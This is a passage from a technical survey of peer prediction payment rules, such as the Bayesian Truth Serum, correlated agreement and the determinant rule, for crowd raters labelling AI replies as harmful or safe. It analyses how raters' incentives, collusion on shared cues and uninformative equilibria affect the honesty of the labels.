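Raters must also be able to predict each other's answers. A rater who knows that 10% of replies are harmful might predict that 10% of raters will say "harmful", forgetting about false alarms. If most raters did this, "harmful" would be more common than predicted on every reply, since 20% of raters say "harmful" even when a reply is safe. A rater who noticed the mistake would earn the most by always saying "harmful".

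Even if a scoring rule rewards honesty, raters may not believe that it does. Miller and colleagues worry that raters who lose money on an honest report will blame honesty instead of chance, and few people will check a proof. They suggest having independent experts vouch for the system. Experiments are needed to show how people respond to such scores.

### When only a few people rate each item

The Bayesian Truth Serum also needs many raters for each item. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) shows that the original method can reward lying when there are only three raters. In the paper's example, an honest rater expects to lose 0.45 points, while a liar expects to gain 0.30.

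In the running example, three raters are too few to make honesty the best choice for a rater who judges "safe". The version for finite groups adds one imaginary answer of each kind to the count, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With three raters, each comparison uses only one other rater's answer. If that answer is "safe", the share who say "harmful" is 33% against a prediction of 21.6%, and if it is "harmful", the share is 67% against 38.5%. Either way, "harmful" looks more common than predicted, so a rater who judges "safe" expects an information score of −0.26 for honesty and 0.46 for lying in each comparison. With the example's figures, honesty becomes the best choice for both judgements only when at least 12 people rate the same reply. This minimum depends on the prior, so a requester who doesn't know the prior can't tell how many raters are enough.

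Witkowski and Parkes designed a version that works with three or more. Raters again give an answer and a prediction. To score Ann, the requester uses the prediction of a second rater, Ben, and the answer of a third, Carol:

1. Take Ben's prediction of the share who will say "harmful".
2. Move it up if Ann said "harmful", or down by the same distance if she said "safe". The distance is as large as possible without going below 0% or above 100% in either direction.
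3. Score the result as a forecast of Carol's answer with the quadratic rule. This is Ann's information score.
4. Score Ann's own prediction against Carol's answer with the same rule, and add the two.

Suppose Ben judged "harmful" and so predicted 38.5%. If Ann knew this, she would put the chance that Carol says "harmful" at 58.4% if she had also judged "harmful", and at 26% if she had judged "safe". Ben's prediction lies between the two. Moving it up gives 76.9% and moving it down gives 0%, so the move that matches Ann's real judgement leaves the forecast closer to her belief than the other move would. The same holds if Ben judged "safe", so honesty is best for Ann even though she doesn't know which prediction Ben made.

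This works because the quadratic rule favours the closest available forecast, a property the logarithmic rule lacks. Witkowski and Parkes rescale the quadratic rule so that each part of the score is between 0 and 1. In the running example, a rater who judges "harmful" then expects an information score of 0.757 for answering honestly and 0.615 for lying. A rater who judges "safe" expects 0.784 for answering honestly and 0.734 for lying.

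No rater can end up owing money, and the requester can release reports after every group of three. The raters must still share a prior, and the method handles only two possible answers. Witkowski and Parkes point out that more answers would also mean more work for raters, who would have to estimate the share of raters giving each one.

Reading adds little to a rater's score. An honest reader averages 1.59 points, while a rater who always says "safe" without reading and predicts 26% averages 1.55. If the effort of reading is worth 10 cents and the requester pays for every point, making reading worthwhile costs an average of about $3.77 per reply. Subtracting a fixed amount would reduce the cost, but some raters might then owe money. With at least four raters, the requester can keep the total payment constant by leaving out one rater at random and giving that person whatever the others don't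 earn. Without a fixed total, raters can collect the maximum of 2 points each by all saying "safe" and predicting that everyone will.

### Rewarding reviewers with a chance of selection

*PeerBTS* (Lyon, Lev and Mattei, 2026) applies the robust version to peer selection, in which applicants review each other's proposals and some win a place. Many reviewers would be tempted to mark down rivals if this improved their own chances. Organisers can prevent this by ensuring that a review never affects the reviewer's own chances, but then reviewers gain nothing by reviewing carefully.

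Lyon and colleagues argue that no fair method can reward both honesty and effort if it collects only reviews. Their proof makes the strong assumption that one reviewer's opinion is unrelated to the others'. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser reward effort using reports alone, by exploiting the correlation between opinions. However, their method requires the organiser to know the prior, and an organiser who doesn't know it has good reason to ask for predictions as well.

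In PeerBTS, reviewers approve or reject each proposal they receive and predict what share of its reviewers will approve it. The organiser fills most places based on the reviews and the rest by a lottery that gives reviewers with higher scores better chances. The same person can win both ways, so PeerBTS sometimes fills fewer places than planned. If the remaining places instead went to the highest scorers who hadn't yet won, a reviewer could review in a way that helps the person just ahead of them win an ordinary place, and then take one of the remaining places themselves.

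Lyon and colleagues simulated 120 applicants competing for 20 places. Better predictors did better in the lottery, but even with nearly the most favourable settings, the best had only about a 20% advantage over the worst. Selection also became less accurate as the lottery filled more places, so they recommend reserving only a few places for it. The simulated reviewers didn't behave strategically, so the results show how well the scores separate good predictors from bad ones but don't show whether the reward would make anyone work harder.

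The small advantage isn't surprising, since readers and non-readers have similar scores in the running example. To widen the gap, the organiser can raise the scores to a power before setting the chances, and the simulations used powers of up to eight. This undermines the guarantee, because raising a proper scoring rule to a power generally makes it improper. The proof in *PeerBTS* omits this step and treats a higher expected score as equivalent to a better chance of winning. In the running example with a power of eight, a rater who judges "harmful" is about four times as likely to win by saying "safe" and predicting that nobody will say "harmful" as by being honest. This happens because the power makes occasional perfect scores worth far more than reliably good ones. A power of one avoids the problem but leaves the incentive weak.

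Lyon and colleagues also acknowledge that the scores in effect reward reviewers for agreeing with the majority. They argue that this still encourages effort, since reviewers have to work out what the majority thinks. In their example, a reviewer who approves 20% of proposals, as others do, gets an information score of 0.68, while one who flips a coin gets 0.5. On the same assumptions, a reviewer who rejected everything would score 0.8. The example assumes that the others predict at random, so it falls outside the conditions under which honesty is an equilibrium, but it shows that agreeing with the majority can take no effort.

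They also report a pilot at a workshop with 53 submissions and 60 reviewers. After a brief first look at six papers each, reviewers predicted each paper's final average score. Their predictions were off by an average of 0.69 points on a five-point scale, and some reviewers were much more accurate than others. This suggests that reviewers can make usable predictions, but to be sure we would need to know how far off they would have been if they had predicted the same middling score for every paper. The pilot had no lottery, so it didn't test the reward.

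### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

Predictions can also help a requester decide which answer to believe. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* page describes them as a way to learn people's "meta-knowledge", or what they know about what others know. Prelec, Seung and McCoy used this idea in a 2017 paper to combine answers to a single question. They choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people gave a different one.

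Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% say yes and expect 90% of people to agree with them. The other 40% say no because they know the capital is Harrisburg, but they expect 70% to say yes because they know the mistake is common. On average, people predict that 18% will say no. The actual share is 40%, so "no", the correct answer, is far more popular than predicted.

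The rule could help with harm that most raters miss. Suppose one reply in five gives a wrong dose, 30% of raters notice it, and 10% raise a false alarm when the dose is right. A majority vote will almost always label a reply "safe" even when the dose is wrong. But raters who judge a reply "harmful" should predict that 19% of others will say "harmful", and those who judge it "safe" should predict that 13% will. With many raters, the surprisingly popular answer is correct whether the dose is wrong or right. A reply with a wrong dose gets 30% "harmful" reports, which is more than either group predicted, and a reply with the right dose gets 10%, which is less.

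Small groups make the rule much less reliable. With ten raters, about a quarter of the replies with the right dose would receive two or more false alarms, enough to make "harmful" surprisingly popular.

The rule also gives raters no reason to be careful or honest, because it only combines answers that the requester already has. Paying raters for those answers requires a separate payment rule, such as the Bayesian Truth Serum. If the question is which of two jokes people prefer, there is no hidden correct answer to find. When 60% prefer one joke, a requester who reports the other as the favorite because its 40% is surprisingly popular is misreporting the raters' preferences.

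## Comparing agreement across many items

The Bayesian Truth Serum asks raters how others will answer because the requester doesn't know how common each answer is. If the same raters judge many similar items, the requester can estimate these frequencies from their answers. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, use the frequencies to pay only for agreement beyond what two raters would reach by chance.

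### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose Ann and Ben mark the same reply. Each earns one point if their answers match. The requester then takes Ann's answer to a second reply and Ben's answer to a third, and subtracts one point if those match. The second and third replies have nothing to do with each other, so matches between them only reflect how often each rater uses each answer. The requester can reduce the role of luck by using more of their other answers. If Ann marks a share f_A of her other replies "harmful" and Ben marks a share f_B, each of them scores

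(1 if they agree on the shared reply, otherwise 0) − [f_A f_B + (1 − f_A)(1 − f_B)].

In the running example, honest raters agree on 68% of shared replies. Their answers to different replies match 0.26² + 0.74² = 61.5% of the time, so they average 0.68 − 0.615 = 0.065 points. A rater who always says "safe" matches an honest peer on 74% of shared replies and 74% of different ones, so they average 0. If both raters always say "safe", they earn a point for agreeing each time, but the requester subtracts a full point, leaving 0. Random guessing also averages 0.

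Each of Ann's answers earns her, on average, the chance that Ben gave the same answer to that reply minus the chance that he gave it to some other reply. If Ben is honest, she can expect the following:

| Private judgement | Expected score for reporting "harmful" | Expected score for reporting "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" | 0.385 − 0.26 = 0.125 | 0.615 − 0.74 = −0.125 |
| "Safe" | 0.216 − 0.26 = −0.044 | 0.784 − 0.74 = 0.044 |

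As with the peer truth serum, raters earn more by reporting honestly as long as their judgements are positively correlated. But the requester no longer has to know that 26% of judgements are "harmful".

If careful reading costs a rater c per reply, the requester must pay at least c / 0.065 per point, which is about $1.54 when c is 10 cents. Honest raters then earn 10 cents per reply on average, because agreement that takes no effort earns nothing. Individual scores can be negative, so Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to every score so that nobody owes money. This would raise the average payment to about $1.64 per reply.

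In their model, the expected score of an honest rater has a simple form. If a share h of replies is harmful, the rater is right with probability a and the peer is right with probability b, it is

2h(1 − h)(2a − 1)(2b − 1).

The example gives 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.065. More accurate raters earn more, but only if their peers do better than a coin flip. The score also shrinks when one answer is nearly always right. If only 1% of replies were harmful, honest raters would average 0.007 points, and the requester would have to pay about $14 per point to cover the same effort. Dasgupta and Ghosh therefore assume a limit on how often the same answer is right.

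Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest rating is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays any rater more, even if raters differ in ability. One other equilibrium pays the same, in which everyone reads carefully and then swaps the labels, because all the matches remain. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider this unnatural and risky for raters. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) shows that no rule that makes honesty an equilibrium without any knowledge of the prior can always pay more for honest labels than for swapped ones.

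### When peers don't read

Nobody reading is still an equilibrium, although everyone then averages 0. A rater's gain from reading is proportional to the share of peers who read. If the requester pays 20c per point, for example, reading is worth the effort only when at least 77% of peers also read. Kong and Schoenebeck describe such a threshold for a broad class of rules, and it is higher for raters who find the work harder.

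Dasgupta and Ghosh show that a few trusted raters can break this equilibrium, even if the requester doesn't know who they are. Any chance of being paired with a careful peer gives reading a positive expected score, while the expected score for guessing is always zero. However, the requester may have to pay a lot per point. If 5% of peers are trustworthy and the rest guess, reading gains a rater only 0.003 points per reply, so the requester has to offer about $31 per point to cover 10 cents of effort. If everyone then starts reading, the average payment is $2 per reply.

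### Correlated agreement

Many rating tasks allow more than two answers. The simplest extension to these tasks still counts only identical answers as matches, but *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) shows that raters can then earn more by giving the same answer for different judgements. Suppose raters judge 60% of replies "safe", 20% "borderline" and 20% "harmful". The table shows how often each pair of judgements occurs on the same reply, minus how often it would occur on two unrelated replies.

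| | Peer judges "safe" | Peer judges "borderline" | Peer judges "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater judges "safe" | 48% − 36% = 12% | 8% − 12% = −4% | 4% − 12% = −8% |
| Rater judges "borderline" | 8% − 12% = −4% | 6% − 4% = 2% | 6% − 4% = 2% |
| Rater judges "harmful" | 4% − 12% = −8% | 6% − 4% = 2% | 10% − 4% = 6% |

If only identical answers count, honest raters earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.12 + 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.20. But when one rater judges a reply "borderline", a peer is more likely than usual to judge it "harmful". If both raters report every reply they judge "borderline" as "harmful", they also earn the two entries of 0.02 beside the diagonal, for a total of 0.24.

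Shnayder and colleagues remove this temptation with a rule called correlated agreement. It counts any pair of answers as a match if the pair has a positive entry in the table. The requester then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a bonus item that both raters judged, and pay one point if their answers count as a match.
2. Choose two different penalty items, one that Ann judged and one that Ben judged, and subtract one point if their answers to these count as a match.

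Raters must not know what each item will be used for. Two raters and three items are enough. The requester needs to know only the signs of the numbers in the table.

Honest raters earn the sum of all the positive entries, here 0.24. No pair of strategies can earn more, because misreporting only changes which entries count, and honest reporting already counts every positive entry and no negative ones. A rater who always gives the same answer earns 0, because each row and column of the table sums to zero.

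Shnayder and colleagues call such a rule informed truthful, meaning that no combination of strategies pays more than everyone being honest, and any combination in which a rater answers without looking at the item pays strictly less. However, some dishonest strategies that require looking may pay the same as honesty. In the example, the "borderline" and "harmful" rows have the same signs, so the two answers are interchangeable under the rule. A rater who skims enough to tell safe replies from the rest earns as much as one who also separates borderline replies from harmful ones. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no scoring table based only on the signs would do better.

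The problem is smaller on some scales. On a five-point scale where neighbouring grades count as matches, a 1 matches a 1 or 2, a 2 matches a 1, 2 or 3, and so on, so no two grades have the same matches. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), a rater whose peer is honest then earns strictly more by being honest than by using any other strategy.

To see how often these conditions hold, Shnayder and colleagues analysed 325,523 peer assessments by students on a large online-course platform, covering 104 questions with up to five possible marks each. Counting only identical marks as matches would have been safe for about a third of the questions with three possible marks and for none of those with more. Correlated agreement could distinguish all the marks in about half of the 104 questions. The analysis assumes that the students marked honestly, which is hard to check.

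A requester who doesn't know the signs can estimate them from the reports. Shnayder and colleagues split the items in half and use the signs from each half to score the other. Raters could try to influence the estimates, but honest reports produce the signs that allow the highest pay, so with enough items no strategy can beat honesty by more than a small margin. The number of items their proof requires grows with the cube of the number of possible answers. Going from two possible answers to five multiplies the required items by about 16, and halving the margin multiplies them by four.

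### Paying for shared information

Kong and Schoenebeck give a general reason why these rules work. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity helps predict another. If a rater alters a judgement before reporting it, the report can't have more mutual information with a peer's report than the original judgement did. So when a requester pays two raters for the mutual information between their reports, neither can earn more by misreporting.

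The best-known measure is Shannon's. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between how often a pair of answers occurs on the same item and how often it would occur by chance:

Σ P(x, y) ln[ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

In the running example this comes to 0.0135, and it would be 0 if either rater guessed. Other measures work too. One adds up the absolute differences between the two frequencies, which gives 4 × 0.0324 = 0.13 in the example. Half of that is 0.065, the honest score under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Kong and Schoenebeck show that half the sum always equals that score when both raters are honest.

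The rules differ when a peer is dishonest. If Ben swaps his labels, an honest Ann earns −0.065 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule and would earn more by swapping hers too. Mutual information stays the same when someone swaps labels, so Ann loses nothing by remaining honest under the rule based on it. Honesty is a dominant strategy under this rule, meaning it pays at least as well as any alternative whatever the peers do. This holds for any number of possible answers, and the requester doesn't need to know the prior.

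Dominance applies only to raters who have already formed a judgement. Reading the items still isn't worthwhile for a rater when nobody else reads them, because the mutual information is then zero for everyone.

The proof also assumes infinitely many items, because the requester must know the exact frequency of every pair of answers. With few items, chance patterns look like shared information. Two raters who guess independently on 100 replies appear to share about 0.005 units of Shannon information on average, which is more than a third of what honest raters actually share.

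### The determinant rule

Kong found a measure that the requester can estimate without this bias, and set it out in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019). It uses the determinant of the table of joint frequencies. With two answers, this is the product of the two agreement cells minus the product of the two disagreement cells. In the running example it is

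0.10 × 0.58 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.0324.

Consistent misreporting by a rater multiplies the determinant by a number between −1 and 1. The number is 0 if the rater ignores the item, −1 if the rater swaps the two labels, and 0.5 if the rater reports half of all "harmful" judgements as "safe". Misreporting therefore can't increase the determinant's absolute value, whatever the peer does. It can still flip the sign, so the requester splits the items into two groups, calculates a determinant from the counts in each, and multiplies the two. Swapping the labels changes both signs, which leaves the product the same.

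A table for C possible answers needs at least C items to have a nonzero determinant, so two groups need at least 2C items, or four when there are two possible answers. The determinant for a group of two replies is 1 if both raters call the same reply "harmful" and the other "safe", −1 if each rater calls a different reply "harmful", and 0 otherwise. The score for all four replies is then 1 in about 1.6% of cases, −1 in 1.2% and 0 in the rest, and honest raters average 0.0042 points. To cover 40 cents of effort for four replies, the requester would have to pay about $95 per point, and raters would occasionally owe that much. Although the guarantee holds for four items, a sensible requester would use far more.

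The determinant rule has an advantage when there are several possible answers. If a rater reports every borderline reply as "harmful", one row of the table is empty, so the determinant is zero. Correlated agreement would pay that rater in full. But a rater who had no reason to say "borderline" in one of the groups would also score zero under the determinant rule.

Kong's guarantee assumes that raters treat every item the same way. A rater might instead look at the whole batch before answering and decide, for example, to mark no more than two replies "harmful". *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (2026) shows that honesty is still an equilibrium under the determinant rule when raters can do this. But honesty is no longer always the best response to dishonest peers, and the rule is no longer informed truthful.

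The main rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Possible answers | Items needed | What the requester must know | Guarantee for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 2 | 3 | That judgements are positively correlated | No equilibrium pays more |
| Correlated agreement | Any number | 3 | Which judgements go together | Nothing pays more, and not looking pays less |
| Correlated agreement with estimated signs | Any number | Many | Nothing | The same, within a small margin |
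| Mutual information | Any number | Infinitely many in the proof | Nothing | Best whatever peers do |
| Determinant | C | 2C | Nothing | Best whatever peers do, if raters treat all items alike |

Surrogate scoring rules instead use many items to estimate how often peers are wrong. They treat a peer's report as an error-prone copy of the truth and correct a proper scoring rule for the errors. Suppose peers are wrong 20% of the time on both harmful and safe replies. If the peer says "harmful", the requester takes 4/3 of the score that the rater's forecast would earn if the reply were harmful and subtracts 1/3 of the score it would earn if the reply were safe. The peer's errors then cancel out on average, so the rater expects the same score as if the requester knew the truth. In the running example, reading would again gain a rater 0.03 points, though individual scores would vary more. The requester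 must estimate the error rates, for instance from how often three raters agree with each other across many items. The requester must also assume that raters are right more often than wrong, because agreement rates would be the same if everyone swapped the labels.

### Items that aren't alike

All the multi-item rules use answers to some items to decide how much to pay for agreement on others. This works only if raters can't tell the items apart before judging them. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that raters who can see which items are hard will be tempted to shirk on them.

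Raters may also be tempted to misreport. Suppose half the replies answer ordinary prompts, where raters are right 95% of the time, and half answer adversarial prompts, where they are right 60% of the time. In both groups, 10% of replies are harmful. Honest raters will label as "harmful" 14% of the first group and 42% of the second, or 28% overall. On an adversarial prompt, a rater who says "harmful" without reading the reply matches an honest peer 42% of the time, while the requester subtracts only 28%, for an average gain of 0.14 points. An honest rater loses an average of 0.015 points on these prompts, because "safe" is less common there than in the whole batch.

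The requester can fix this by comparing adversarial prompts only with each other. Raters who always say "harmful" then earn nothing, but honest raters earn only 0.007 points because raters are often wrong. The requester therefore has to pay about $14 per point to make reading worthwhile. The fix also depends on the requester noticing every difference that raters notice. If raters can match on something that varies from reply to reply and is easier to see than harm, such as length, subtracting chance agreement doesn't help.

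It is also still hard to get raters to report minority opinions on recognisable items. Only 20% of raters object to the joke, and a rater who does expects to earn 0.20 − 0.26 = −0.06 for saying so and 0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06 for hiding it.

### Raters with different standards

Raters don't have to be equally strict or equally accurate. With two possible answers, each pair's judgements only need to be positively correlated. Correlated agreement also allows raters to differ, as long as the correlations between answers have the same signs for every pair of raters. But a rater's pay will depend on their partner. In the running example, a rater who is right 80% of the time earns only a third as much when their partner is right 60% of the time instead of 80%.

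Opposing standards are a more serious problem. Suppose raters mark replies about a political dispute as "biased" or "fair", and each label is equally common. Raters from the same camp agree 80% of the time and raters from opposite camps 20%, which is 0.3 above and 0.3 below the 50% expected by chance. If only 30% of raters belong to Ann's camp, she can expect 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.3 = −0.12 points if she answers honestly and 0.12 if she reverses every judgement.

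The requester could pair raters within camps, and may be able to identify those camps from the raters' answers. *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) describes a version of correlated agreement that groups similar raters. Grouping also reduces the data needed, since the requester doesn't have to estimate a separate table for every pair. However, raters must still have enough items in common for the requester to find the groups.

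### Too few shared items

The company must pay for a second judgement on every shared item, so it has a reason to share few of them. The guarantees concern expected scores, and a rater's mean score over a small batch can be far from the expected one. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, using all the available answers, an honest rater in the running example has an expected score of 0.065 points per reply. Over 25 shared replies, the standard deviation of the rater's mean score is about 0.083, which is larger than the expected score. Over 100 replies it falls to about 0.042, but a rater who guesses "harmful" 26% of the time will still outscore an honest one roughly one time in eight.

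Luck matters less to a rater who judges thousands of replies and cares only about total pay. It matters more if raters dislike risk, or if the company pays bonuses only for high scores.

### Judgements richer than the permitted answers

In the running example, a rater's private judgement is either "harmful" or "safe". Real raters form finer impressions and then decide how harmful an item must seem before they label it "harmful". *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies what happens when payments affect that decision.

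In their main example, each rater's impression of an item is a number, the sum of a component that all raters share and the rater's own error. Both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a company wants raters to mark a reply "harmful" only if their impression is above 1, which is true of about 24% of replies. A rater whose impression is exactly 1 knows that some of it is probably error, and so expects only a 34% chance that a peer's impression is above 1.

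Under output agreement, this rater does better by saying "safe", because 34% is less than half. Other raters near the line do the same, so the line moves up. Frongillo and colleagues show that it keeps moving until everyone marks everything "safe". A line at exactly 0 would be an unstable equilibrium, because the slightest error would start the same process in one direction or the other.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule lowers the line instead. It compares 34% with the overall frequency of 24%, so the borderline rater gains by saying "harmful". While others keep their line at 1, a rater gains by saying "harmful" whenever their impression is above about 0.27, which covers 42% of replies. As others do the same, the line falls towards 0, where raters mark the worse half of replies "harmful", although the company asked for only the worst quarter. This equilibrium is stable, and the answers still carry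 information.

Frongillo and colleagues find that where the line falls often depends only on how impressions are distributed, so the company can't choose it. They reach similar conclusions for the determinant rule and the robust version of the Bayesian Truth Serum, and extend the analysis to correlated agreement. This matters for safety rating, where guidelines are often meant to specify exactly how bad a reply must be to count as harmful.

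They suggest asking for finer answers than the company needs. Raters might choose between "low", "medium" and "high" harm and be paid under correlated agreement, and the company would then decide which answers to treat as "harmful". The company can also influence where raters draw the lines between the three answers by adjusting the rule's settings. In the bell-curve model, this gives the company a wider choice of stable lines than any of the two-answer rules.

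## How raters can agree without judging

Every rule described so far can make careful, honest rating an equilibrium under the right conditions, but each also has an uninformative equilibrium. Suppose none of Ann's peers read the replies they rate. Her judgement of a reply then doesn't help her predict what a peer will report, so the same answer earns her the most whether she finds the reply harmful or safe. She has no reason to read it, and neither do her peers.

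No way of paying raters for agreement can rule out an equilibrium in which they ignore the replies. Raters who ignore the replies can only guess each other's answers, and a theorem by the mathematician John Nash guarantees that this guessing game has an equilibrium, though raters may have to randomise. It is still an equilibrium when raters are free to read the replies, because no rater gains by reading them if the others don't. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) write in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that raters can earn rewards only for coordination, not for accuracy.

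Coordination may also pay better than honest rating. In the running example, raters who all say "safe" under the quadratic rule score 0.907 each, while honest raters average 0.626. At the $6.80 per point that made reading worthwhile, raters who all say "safe" earn about $6.20 per reply without having to read anything, while honest raters earn about $4.30.

The requester can't solve this by adjusting the payments for each pair of answers. With two possible answers, raters gain from honesty only if a match pays more than a mismatch, whichever answer the peer gives. The highest payment is therefore always for a match on one of the answers, and raters who all give that answer earn it every time. For example, if mismatches pay nothing, honest raters earn $1.12 per reply, but raters who all say "harmful" earn about $3.20.

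*Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics* (Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, 2016) describes a way around this that Jurca and Faltings proposed in 2009. The requester compares each rater's report with those of three peers. The rater earns the main payment if exactly two peers agree with them, a small payment if none do, and nothing if all three do. Everyone saying "safe" is then no longer an equilibrium, because a lone dissenter would earn the small payment instead of nothing. But raters can still ignore the replies and randomise. In the running example, suppose the main payment is 1 for "safe" and 2.4 for "harmful", and the small one is 0.1. If raters who don't read the replies say "harmful" about 3.5% of the time, both answers earn about 0.10 and nobody gains by changing. This uninformative equilibrium pays about a quarter of the 0.40 that honest raters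 would average.

Other rules also make blind agreement unattractive. Raters who all say "safe" earn zero on average under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) works out every equilibrium of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's method for two possible judgements. It also slightly modifies the method so that honesty generally pays more than any other equilibrium, but the requester must know how judgements are distributed. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), people update a forecast one after another, and their payments depend on later forecasts instead of the true outcome. Everyone giving the same uninformative forecast is still an equilibrium, but it pays nothing to anyone after the first person.

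### Agreeing on something other than quality

Gao and colleagues argue that these remedies don't account for what else raters can see. A student who glances at an essay notices its length, formatting and grammatical errors. Features like these can act as a shared cue, which is something raters can notice with little effort and agree on without judging quality.

Suppose that the word "however" appears in half of the harmful replies and half of the safe ones, and that all raters mark a reply "harmful" if it contains the word. They agree on every shared reply. Their answers to different replies match half the time, so under correlated agreement they average 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points, compared with 0.065 for honest raters. At $1.54 per point, the rate that just covers an honest rater's effort, they earn 77 cents per reply for almost no work. A rater who reads carefully while the others follow the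 word averages zero, because the word is unrelated to harm. Answering by the word is therefore an equilibrium, and the reports contain no information about harm even though they vary from reply to reply.

The word also beats honesty under most of the other rules:

| Rule | Honest raters' average score | Score if everyone answers by the word |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.68 | 1 |
| Peer truth serum, with updated frequencies | 1.17 | 2 |
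| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | 1.59 | 2 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.065 | 0.5 |
| Shannon mutual information | 0.0135 | 0.69 |
| Determinant rule, per four replies | 0.0042 | 0.25 |

Raters can't raise their total pay under the original Bayesian Truth Serum, but a cue still saves them the effort of reading.

These figures are consistent with the strong guarantees for honesty that come with the last three rules in the table, because those guarantees assume that a rater's judgement is all the rater knows about a reply. Under that assumption, altering the judgement can't make it a better guide to a peer's report. But a rater who answers by the word is reporting a second piece of information, which predicts peers' reports perfectly if they use the word too.

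### The argument in general

Gao and colleagues prove that this problem affects every universal rule, meaning one that works for any group of three or more raters and doesn't require the requester to know how judgements are distributed. The proof is short:

1. Take two patterns of judgements that the rule can elicit, in the sense that reporting them honestly is an equilibrium. Choose them so that every rater earns at least as much from the first pattern as from the second.
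2. Imagine a task in which a cue follows the first pattern and quality follows the second. The requester wants reports on quality, but raters earn at least as much if they all report the cue.
3. If judging quality takes effort and noticing the cue doesn't, every rater is strictly better off when they all report the cue.

The two patterns can even be identical. Suppose that 10% of replies are sarcastic, that sarcasm is unrelated to harm, and that raters recognise both sarcastic and sincere replies correctly 80% of the time. If they all mark replies that seem sarcastic as "harmful", any two raters will give each pair of answers exactly as often as if they were honestly judging harm. Any rule that uses only reports must pay the same on average in both cases, so raters do better to report sarcasm if it is easier to notice than harm.

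This version of the argument holds even if the requester knows the usual frequencies. Such a requester would notice if raters suddenly agreed on every reply and marked half of them "harmful", but could not detect the switch from judging harm to judging sarcasm without reading the replies.

The theorem shows that for every universal rule there is some task where following a cue pays better than rating honestly, but not that every task has such a cue. If harm is obvious and raters disagree about everything else, honesty may still be the best-paid equilibrium. Honest rating also remains an equilibrium when there is such a cue, and the theorem doesn't predict which equilibrium raters will choose.

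Gao and colleagues simplify by assuming that the cue takes no effort, looks the same to everyone and has nothing to do with quality. *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020), which summarises a later version of their work, allows the cue to be correlated with quality. This is more realistic but makes the damage harder to see.

Suppose that 60% of harmful replies and 20% of safe ones mention drugs, and that raters mark every reply that mentions drugs "harmful". They will mark 24% of replies "harmful", close to the 26% that honest raters would mark. A reply with one such mark has a 25% chance of being harmful, not much below the 31% for an honest mark. When the requester combines reports, three independent honest marks raise the chance of harm to 88%, but three marks based on the mention of drugs leave it at 25%. A requester who took these raters'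 perfect agreement as a sign of quality would therefore be misled. Correlated agreement still pays them 0.36 points per reply, more than five times the honest average.

*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) offers one possible reply, which assumes that raters who make more effort know what those who make less would say. Someone who has graded an essay carefully can guess the grade it would get at a glance, but a rater who only glanced at it can't guess the careful grade. The requester can therefore ask raters for their own judgement and, optionally, for the one they would expect from a hasty rater, which could help distinguish considered judgements from first impressions. The assumption is plausible when the cue is a first impression that everyone shares, but less so when some raters have secretly agreed on a word, because a careful rater outside the group wouldn't know the word.

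Gao and colleagues turn to trusted evaluations of some items instead, which give the requester something to compare with reports other than more reports.

### Collusion, convergence and laziness

Raters can explicitly collude to rely on a cue, for example by choosing a word together in a chat group. They don't have to trust each other for long, because once enough of them use the word, each rater benefits from using it too.

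In the running example, under correlated agreement, two raters who use the word average 0.5 points, two honest raters average 0.065, and a mixed pair averages zero. Even if reading took no effort, using the word would pay better than honesty once about 11% of peers used it. If the requester pays $2 per point and reading takes effort that a rater values at 10 cents, that share falls to just under 3%. Random pairing, which helped to protect the ESP game, is a weak defence here. A colluding rater will usually meet an honest peer and earn nothing, but the occasional match with another colluder earns enough to make up for it.

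Raters can also converge on a cue without communicating. According to the 2020 summary, students in a large class might be unlikely to settle on one superficial feature of an essay, but those who combine several features could still arrive at similar estimates. Suppose half of all replies tend to look bad at first glance and the rest tend to look good, and each rater independently gets the typical impression of a reply 90% of the time. Raters who report their first impressions would then agree on 82% of shared replies and average 0.32 points, still about five times the honest average. Raters could also use a chatbot's assessment of each reply as a cue.

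Individual laziness is different because a lazy rater isn't trying to match anyone. If a rater's peers read carefully and the rater bases answers on something unrelated to harm, the rater's score averages zero. But lazy raters may well notice the same things. If many of them skim, even independently, their reports will start to match, and the requester will pay them for matching.

These differences affect what the requester can do. Keeping raters from contacting each other makes collusion harder, but it doesn't stop two strangers from having the same first impression. Paying more per point gives a lazy rater a reason to work if most peers are careful, but if peers follow a cue, it increases the reward for following that cue.

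### Which equilibrium raters learn

Few raters will work out the equilibria of a payment rule. They are more likely to try something, see what it earns and adjust. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes simulated this with replicator dynamics, a model that biologists first used to study evolution. Each member of a large population follows one strategy, such as honest rating or always saying "safe". If x is the share of raters who follow a strategy, U is what it pays on average and A is the average pay of the whole population, the share changes at the rate

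x(U − A).

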